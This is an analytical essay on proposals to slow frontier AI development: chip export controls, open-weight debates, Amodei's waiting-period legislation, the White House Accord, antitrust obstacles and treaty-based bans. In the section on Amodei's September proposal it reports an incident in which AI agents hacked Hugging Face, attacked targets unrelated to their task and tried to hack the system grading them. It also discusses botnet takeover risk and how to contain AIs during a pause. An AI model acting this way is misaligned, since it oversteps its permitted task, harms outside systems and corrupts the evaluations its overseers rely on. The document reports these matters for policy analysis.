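Export controls are meant to stop a rival from training a strong model. A developer can't impose them, but it can lobby for them, as Anthropic has done for years. In November, Amodei again supported both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

Anthropic's *2028* paper argues that China has the talent, energy and data to compete but too few chips. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

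Chinese developers have several ways around the current controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They can do this because the controls cover the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

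Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed these gaps, obstructed distillation and secured its 12-to-24-month lead. If an American company makes an advance as large as Mythos that year, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. In the second, policy has stayed the same or loosened, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies also sell cheap AI throughout the developing world, and they can export their own older chips because American chips meet part of the demand in China.

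The two scenarios differ in chip controls, distillation and the speed of AI adoption, so they don't show how much each measure would add to the lead. The measures also overlap, because effective distillation requires a certain amount of compute, which chip controls would make harder to get. The observation in Anthropic's May paper that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open models has held up poorly. In July, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close enough to the American frontier to alarm Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

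Critics of export controls expect them to push China into making better chips and more efficient models. Anthropic answers that China was already investing heavily in chips before the controls, with limited success, and that finding more efficient methods itself takes compute. The second answer is only partly convincing where distillation is possible, because a developer that trains on another model's outputs can get some of the benefit of experiments it lacked the compute to run.

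Amodei supports three bills in the US Congress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called MATCH and AI Overwatch a good first step. Mowshowitz lists all three bills as the requests in his November essay.

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Stops sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and gives Congress power over advanced chip exports |
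| Chip Security Act | Requires businesses to track their chips, to make smuggling harder |
| MATCH Act | Pushes American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

All three are in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Congress had not yet passed it, but the House could vote that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). They quote a former White House official who considers the bill's version of the MATCH Act softer than the original. He also says the bill would require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would deal with the Southeast Asian data centres. The ban would still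 leave a legal route to good chips, because the US government allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

Chipmakers and AI developers have different interests in export controls. Nvidia loses customers under them, and last year it led a successful effort, with White House backing, to strip a similar measure from the defence bill. An American AI developer loses nothing directly when Nvidia can't sell to China, and may even find chips easier to buy.

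### What the extra time is for

A dangerous capability spreads by the fastest available route, so measures against slower routes don't add to the delay. Suppose thieves would need 30 months to obtain the capability, distillers 10, and a rival working independently 14. It would then spread after 10 months, even if thieves needed twice as long. Stopping distillation would add four months. Any further delay would require slowing independent work, for example with chip controls.

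Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that AI may soon help people cause catastrophic harm and that society isn't ready. But she doubts that a dangerous capability can be kept from them indefinitely. Building the most advanced model takes more and more compute, so chip controls can limit how many developers reach the frontier. But any particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, rapidly gets cheaper to build once one developer has achieved it. If a model costs a billion dollars to train and the cost falls tenfold a year, training an equally capable one costs a million dollars three years later. Inspectors who began by watching five companies would then have to watch thousands of possible developers.

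The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and argues that enforcement was feasible only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Large clusters of advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for frontier training, but Toner notes that a task which needs a world-class cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. The regime would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

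Toner would use the delay to prepare. She calls the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During it, governments and companies could teach power and water utilities about coming attacks, build new defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasts would lengthen the buffer by letting this work start earlier. Limited non-proliferation would also lengthen it, and Toner favours keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Glasswing, which Anthropic started a year after she wrote, is close to what she proposed.

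Whether this works depends on whether the buffer lasts long enough to build a defence. A software company can fix a known flaw in days or weeks, though many customers will be slow to install the fix. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei expects biology to be much worse, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence takes years even in the best case. Some of Toner's measures, such as DNA screening, take less time than a vaccine. But she is pessimistic about the world's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she excludes AI takeover from her argument. The acceleration in AI research since the summer of 2026 makes her approach harder to carry out, but it also makes lasting containment less plausible.

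### The case for open weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, urges Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The signatories admit that such models carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company can. They also want customers to be able to run AI on their own machines and adapt it without depending on a single supplier.

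What happened to Fable 5 may be the strongest evidence for their position. A hospital or bank that relied on it lost access without warning, for reasons the government hadn't explained. An organisation that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks the episode made it reasonable for companies to worry about restrictions on open models too.

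The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. Restricted access also has a political drawback, because a company that decides who may use the best security tool decides whose software gets repaired first, and a small utility or a foreign government may not get access. Amodei shares some of this concern. He worries that it will soon be unsafe to entrust AI fully to either companies or governments, and he proposes regulation and stronger internal checks on companies. But his plan for a coalition of democracies that share chips and deny them to adversaries would still leave a few companies and governments with a great deal of power.

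Amodei replied to the letter three days later in Anthropic's statement, accepting much of it. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and regards the harmless ones as a public good. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release.

The same test would probably be harder for an open model to pass, because the model has to be safe even after users have removed whatever safeguards they can, whereas the developer of a closed model can rely on monitoring and refusals. If a government could block models that fail, the most capable open models might never come out, even without a law banning open models as a category. Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous those models are, which the tests should measure.

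Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree less about distillation than their public quarrel suggests. The signatories defend distillation as a common technique for improving models, but they consider "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" a legitimate concern that calls for targeted legal remedies. Amodei wants much the same, though they would still have to agree on which kinds of distillation are unlawful.

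### Who gains when others hold back

Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free competitors put pressure on its prices. Shepard (2026) notes in *Fortune* that open models encourage more people to use AI, which increases chip sales for companies like Nvidia. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

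OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, although they too depend on closed models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three share. Signing was a small concession, however, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish the weights of its best model.

A simple calculation shows why a developer wants everyone else to hold back from openly releasing a dangerous capability. Suppose that containing the capability is worth 3 points to each developer, that holding back costs each one 1 point in lost business, and that a single open release ends containment for everyone. If all the others hold back, a developer gets 2 points by holding back too and 0 by releasing. If anyone else releases, a developer that holds back only loses a point. This is a stag hunt with many players, and developers who trust each other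 could keep the capability contained.

If holding back lowers one developer's payoff by 4 points, because open release is its main way of winning users from richer rivals, that developer does better by releasing its model regardless of what the others do. Once it releases, the leaders' restraint can no longer contain the capability, although it may have delayed the spread. Developers a little behind the frontier are the most likely to be in this position. They can't charge frontier prices, but their models may be capable enough to be dangerous.

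Published weights also can't be recovered. A company that breaks an agreement to slow down can slow down again, but one that regrets an open release can only stop publishing new models. A leader that wants to contain a capability therefore has to keep other developers from releasing it, even when they would gain by doing so. A law can do that for American developers. Chip controls can delay foreign developers but can't make them keep their weights private. Anthropic acknowledges that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks this may be possible, at least for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

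## Developers agreeing to slow down together

Leading developers could also limit themselves if their rivals did the same. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about how to make that possible. They want the US government to back an international effort to create the technical tools and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

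The employees worry that recursive self-improvement could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time", and that nobody yet has the tools to use it, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

The signatories include some of the people who decide what gets built, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks", although Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, opposes a coordinated slowdown.

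John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It would help developers in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

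The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. A slowdown of this kind could exempt weaker models, and it could cover one country or many. The group, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation in its plan *AI 2040*, but it now thinks it may be good to start domestically.

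### Amodei's September proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, and the second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

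Amodei saw little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023 because he could not see what developers would do with the extra time. The models of that year could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. Amodei thinks that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk.

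Only the first of the essay's three steps, embedded evaluators, came with a commitment. The commitment binds only Anthropic, which has since begun working with evaluators. The limits on speed are part of the second step, which Anthropic can't take alone because it requires coordination among companies in democratic countries.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and said the companies could begin without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed.

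These replies endorsed a general direction. Altman's was fairly specific, but it concerned safety requirements, which a company could meet while still moving as fast as it could. The replies therefore don't show how much speed any of these companies would give up. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

### A waiting period in law

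On 30 November Amodei followed up with an outline for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five parts.

| Part of the outline | What it would require | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Small |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Can stop a particular model |
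| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators inside every frontier company, as Anthropic now has | None directly |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait before a significantly more capable model helps improve the next one | Slows every generation |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that block models without matching gains in safety and security | Depends on how safety research goes |

Amodei suggests the legal wait should last about 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with 14 days, during which the new model can still do safety and security work. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more will follow. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better ways of detecting misuse. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could end them if its rivals don't follow.

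The delay caused by a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the company keeps using the old model during a wait of *W* days. In that time it does work that would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the wait delays it by *W* − *W*/*s* days. For three possible speed-ups, the delay in days is as follows.

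| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 times | 9 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 times | 13 | 54 | 81 |

Waiting to use a new model for research barely delays progress if the model is hardly better at it than the old one. The delay is longest when recursive self-improvement is strongest, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down, but it is never longer than the wait itself. If AI eventually compressed a year's research into a week, a 90-day wait would make up nearly all the time between one generation and the next.

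With two equal developers, a threefold speed-up and a 75-day wait, a developer that waits alone falls 50 days behind. If both wait, both finish 50 days later and neither gains on the other. Either one could still gain 50 days on the other by skipping the wait.

If developers only promise each other to wait, any of them can still gain those 50 days by breaking the promise. A law removes that incentive only if the expected penalty outweighs the gain. If regulators catch one violator in three, the penalty must be equivalent to a delay of more than 150 days, such as blocking the model's release for over five months.

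The law also has to apply to every developer that could take the lead. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a Chinese developer six months behind got the same threefold speed-up and did not wait, it would catch up in about four generations. It would take longer if its models were still too weak to help much with research, or if it had too few chips to use them widely. If only American developers have to wait, the law therefore relies on export controls to keep Chinese developers from getting the full speed-up.

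Companies could also obey the rule without slowing much. Anthropic's wait begins when training ends, so a developer might get useful research out of an unfinished model. It might also release improvements in small steps, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last. The exemption for safety work is hard to police, because better tools for running experiments help capabilities research as well as safety research. Amodei's third principle, embedded evaluators, partly addresses this, because someone inside the company could see what the model was doing.

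### The White House Accord

Two months earlier, on 29 September, Trump hosted the companies' leaders in Washington, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is the only document on AI safety that the main American rivals have signed together this year. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the title refers to AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for it.

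The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
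2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

None of the four layers limits the speed of AI development. A company can satisfy all four while training its next model as fast as its chips allow, as long as its auditors keep up. Fixing a problem might take time, but the company's own board decides whether the fix is good enough. Zuckerberg and Huang, who both oppose a coordinated slowdown, could therefore sign without changing their minds. On the same day, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

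There is also no penalty for ignoring the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He said about ten people would watch over the enterprise and he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Within days he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A president can make life difficult for a company without any formal penalty, as happened to Anthropic in June. But Trump has told companies to police themselves, and White House pressure has mostly been against slowing down.

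Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what they signed up to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the race's dynamics.

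Those present disagreed about what the Accord meant. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions fit the text because it includes the possibility that the steps might one day become law.

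The Accord may still be useful for a later slowdown. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to discuss slowing down. Outside auditors who already know a company's systems could also check whether it complies with a limit on the pace of development, if one is ever set. Amodei has cited the Accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. That comparison is generous, since an auditor who visits occasionally sees much less than one who works inside the company.

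### Why rivals can't simply agree

A private agreement among developers to slow down could violate competition law. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits businesses from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal without considering whether they had any benefits. Price-fixing agreements are in this category, and agreements to limit output usually are too, because scarcity pushes prices up.

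AI companies that slowed down together would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly, so customers would get less for the same subscription. A court might treat this as a limit on output, even though the companies would not be selling fewer answers, or it might weigh the harm against the benefits. Regulators have acted against similar agreements before. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required.

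Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, the AI companies would be holding back one they consider dangerous, but this difference helps them less than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The argument for an agreed slowdown rests on almost the same assumption.

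On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies made an illegal deal largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his proposal and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed. They argue that progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" reduces the value of a subscription. When the Associated Press reported the suit the next day, the class was still only proposed and the companies had not responded.

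Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also thinks that AI "could kill us all", and that this is more likely if "private self-serving agreements" between for-profit companies decide how to keep it safe. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or for an exemption. Such an objection would be unlikely to succeed, because American law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government.

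The plaintiffs have a difficult case on the public facts. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. Four executives praised the same essay on the same day, which is suggestive, and the law doesn't require a written contract. But Altman was endorsing a federal framework, and none of the reported replies set a pace that a court could compare with what the company did next. The subscribers would also have to show harm, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November.

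Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage cooperation. Plaintiffs who win recover three times their losses, and each company in a conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. If 20 million subscribers each lost ten dollars, the judgment would be $600 million. Long before any judgment, lawyers could demand the companies' internal messages about how fast they planned to develop AI. The suit does not name Meta, whose chief executive pushed back against a slowdown.

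The law forbids less than it may seem to, however. A company may decide on its own to slow down, so Anthropic's 14 days and its six-week delay in training are probably legal as long as it did not arrange them with rivals. Companies can publish safety research, warn each other about attacks, and develop common tests if each remains free to decide what to do with the results. Joint research ventures that notify the government can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. Altman was therefore right that much of the work could begin without an exemption. The legal risk rises sharply when rivals discuss release dates, training runs or a maximum rate of progress, and an agreed slowdown requires such discussions.

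### What government permission would change

Amodei suggested in September that the government should mediate between the companies or "at least enable" their discussions by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would help the companies find out whether they could agree to slow down but, depending on its wording, might not protect the agreement itself.

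Who issued it would also matter. If the Justice Department promised not to sue, subscribers, state attorneys general and foreign regulators still could. Trump's signature on the Accord is not an exemption either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for getting approval and the companies had not followed it.

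Congress could exempt frontier developers from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has formally approved for national defence, but using it for a slowdown would require a president who wanted one. Either route would make the agreement legal, but a company would still gain just as much by breaking it unless the exemption came with a way to enforce the agreement.

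The November outline deals with both problems. If a statute requires every frontier developer to wait, none has to make an agreement with a rival, and the government penalizes any that cheat. This may be why Amodei's proposals have moved from coordination towards legislation, although the reason he gives is urgency. The politics are also shifting a little. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) notes, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

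### Who would benefit from the rules

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a regulated industry gets rules written for its own benefit. A permanent team of evaluators and testing by licensed outsiders would take a larger share of a newcomer's budget than of Anthropic's. The companies that helped write the rules would also know best how to comply with them.

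Amodei answers that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up well behind them would be exempt. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. An industry writing its own rules would usually want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz, who is critical of much else in the essay, strongly agrees with Amodei on both.

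The wait would hurt the leader more than a company outside the rules. With a threefold speed-up and a 75-day wait, a follower that didn't have to wait would gain 50 days in every generation until it got close enough to the frontier for the law to cover it. The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for the few companies already at the front. They would keep their order, and Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

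An older version of the complaint is about profit. The title of a July opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, says that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". A joint slowdown could indeed be profitable. Competition forces each company to spend enormous sums on the next model before earning back the cost of the last one, and a slower schedule would let all of them earn more from each model.

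According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 issue price the week before the November essay, then rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading after it. Investors may have expected higher profits, fewer disasters, or something else. The best evidence against the profit motive is that Anthropic delayed its own training and moved staff off capability work before any rival had promised to do the same, whereas a company interested only in a cartel would have waited for the others to join.

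### Delayed benefits and the Chinese lead

Slower progress would also delay cures and other benefits. Trump bases his promise not to stifle AI on this concern, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also takes it seriously. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so the extra year or two he wants would add substantially to patients' wait.

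He replies that progress "will still seem fast" and that the wait would make a catastrophe less likely. The objection is also weaker because the wait restricts using a new model to build better AI, so a hospital or a biology laboratory could use the model from the first day. But Anthropic's pause in general releases keeps new models from such users, and the proposed capability thresholds could do the same by law.

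The objection that carries most weight in Washington is competition with China. Trump told reporters in September that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". He had just agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but rejected further cooperation, saying "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) treated this as rejecting Amodei's kind of global coordination, at least for now.

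Amodei and Mowshowitz, by contrast, think the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as chip controls. But a lead of 6 to 12 months would cover the wait for only a few generations of models. After that, the United States would have to stop waiting, extend its lead by other means, or persuade China to join. The employees asked for an international effort from the beginning, which suggests that they did not expect an American slowdown to last on its own.

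### Too little

Other critics think the plan would barely slow AI development. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened the proposal in Amodei's September essay to slowing to about 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. After reading the November essay, Häggström (2026) revised that figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

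He criticizes the 14-day wait. He assumes that recursive self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities, an assumption he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, but the delay would be shorter because research continues with the older model during each wait.

Amodei describes the 14 days as a "first small step", and the law he proposes would cause a much longer delay. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540 days. With a threefold speed-up, the actual delay would be 240 to 360 days, close to the lower end of the year or two he hoped for in September. That depends on Congress passing the law, Trump or his successor enforcing it, and the six generations not shrinking to three. Häggström would still object that slower development can also end in disaster, and he wants it to stop.

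## A ban enforced by treaty and inspection

Amodei's waiting period would slow the leading developers on their way to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Some people think governments should forbid building superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. They doubt that careful developers can achieve much by holding back while others carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A halt therefore has to cover everyone, including countries that never agreed to it, which no company can arrange.

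A November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team contains a full draft treaty. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from July 2026, relies on the same two governments but would allow much more AI development.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules, which limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model.

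| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

DeepSeek trained its January 2025 model R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

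Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use.

Better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computing power alone ineffective, so the treaty would also ban research into training general-purpose models more efficiently, spreading training over scattered sites, and designing better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough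 that governments might be able to keep track of them.

Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country, member or not, worked towards superintelligence, the others would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could seize its chips or sabotage or bomb its data centres, but they would have to stop once the threat was gone. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters.

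Cheating by one of the two leading powers would be harder to deal with. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each could still spy on the other, and the draft lets any member act on credible evidence without asking the Council first. But if sanctions failed, the remaining option would be to attack a nuclear power.

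A frontier developer would give up its next model and most of its research. It would keep its data centres, under inspection, and could continue selling access to its existing models. Its shareholders would lose heavily, since much of the company's value depends on models it has yet to build.

The draft is more lenient toward existing models than a treaty signed today could be. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the models of the time probably couldn't do enough AI research to matter. They warned that once models could automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training. With recursive self-improvement now under way, inspectors would probably have to check what companies do with Claude and GPT, which is harder than checking whether they are training new models.

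### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt, who had ranked strong cooperation between governments first in his own list of plans, is one of the six authors named in an *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it.

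| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028–2029 | An American president decides to seek a deal with China |
| By 2030 | The two countries have the monitoring in place |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at AI as capable as the best human experts |
| About 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AIs they have come to trust, and superintelligence follows |

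Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, explains its monitoring in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the start. Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips through sales records and the size of the data centres. Nearly all chips would then go to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could enter.

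Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, discussed the plan in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion data centre.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, though not their customers' conversations. Kokotajlo expects this to improve safety research, expose bad practices and show the public what values companies are putting into their models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports publication because it would let people learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. Publication would also weaken the motive for racing, since a company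 could not keep a better method to itself.

During the pause, the expert-level AIs would work on alignment while guards and slow network connections kept them inside their data centres. If the AIs didn't solve it, the pause could continue.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would all keep training and selling models under Plan A, but they would give up their secrets, and the leaders would also give up their advantage.

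### How long a ban can last

Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable and would halt AI development for decades if necessary. Plan A would probably be too risky by their standard, because Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt it. He compares this to Russian roulette but thinks the alternatives are worse.

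Alexander's main reason for not going slower is that agreements fall apart. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. The 1.5 per cent of chips that escaped tracking could also power a secret project, though the authors think it would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The longer a ban lasts, the less hardware a dangerous model will need.

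According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the people who proposed Plan A estimate a chance of about 48 per cent that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk stayed constant, the deal would have a 27 per cent chance of surviving intact for 20 years and a 14 per cent chance of surviving for 30. A ban that has to last for decades would need much better odds, which it might get if governments grew used to it.

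Plan A could also come too late. In July, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The president in his scenario starts looking for a deal around then, and the monitoring technology needs another year or two.

If the agreement collapsed, the world could be worse off than if nobody had tried it. Under Plan A, companies would improve their models mainly by adding chips, because governments can monitor chips more easily than ideas. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By Plan A's estimate, each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. Self-improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

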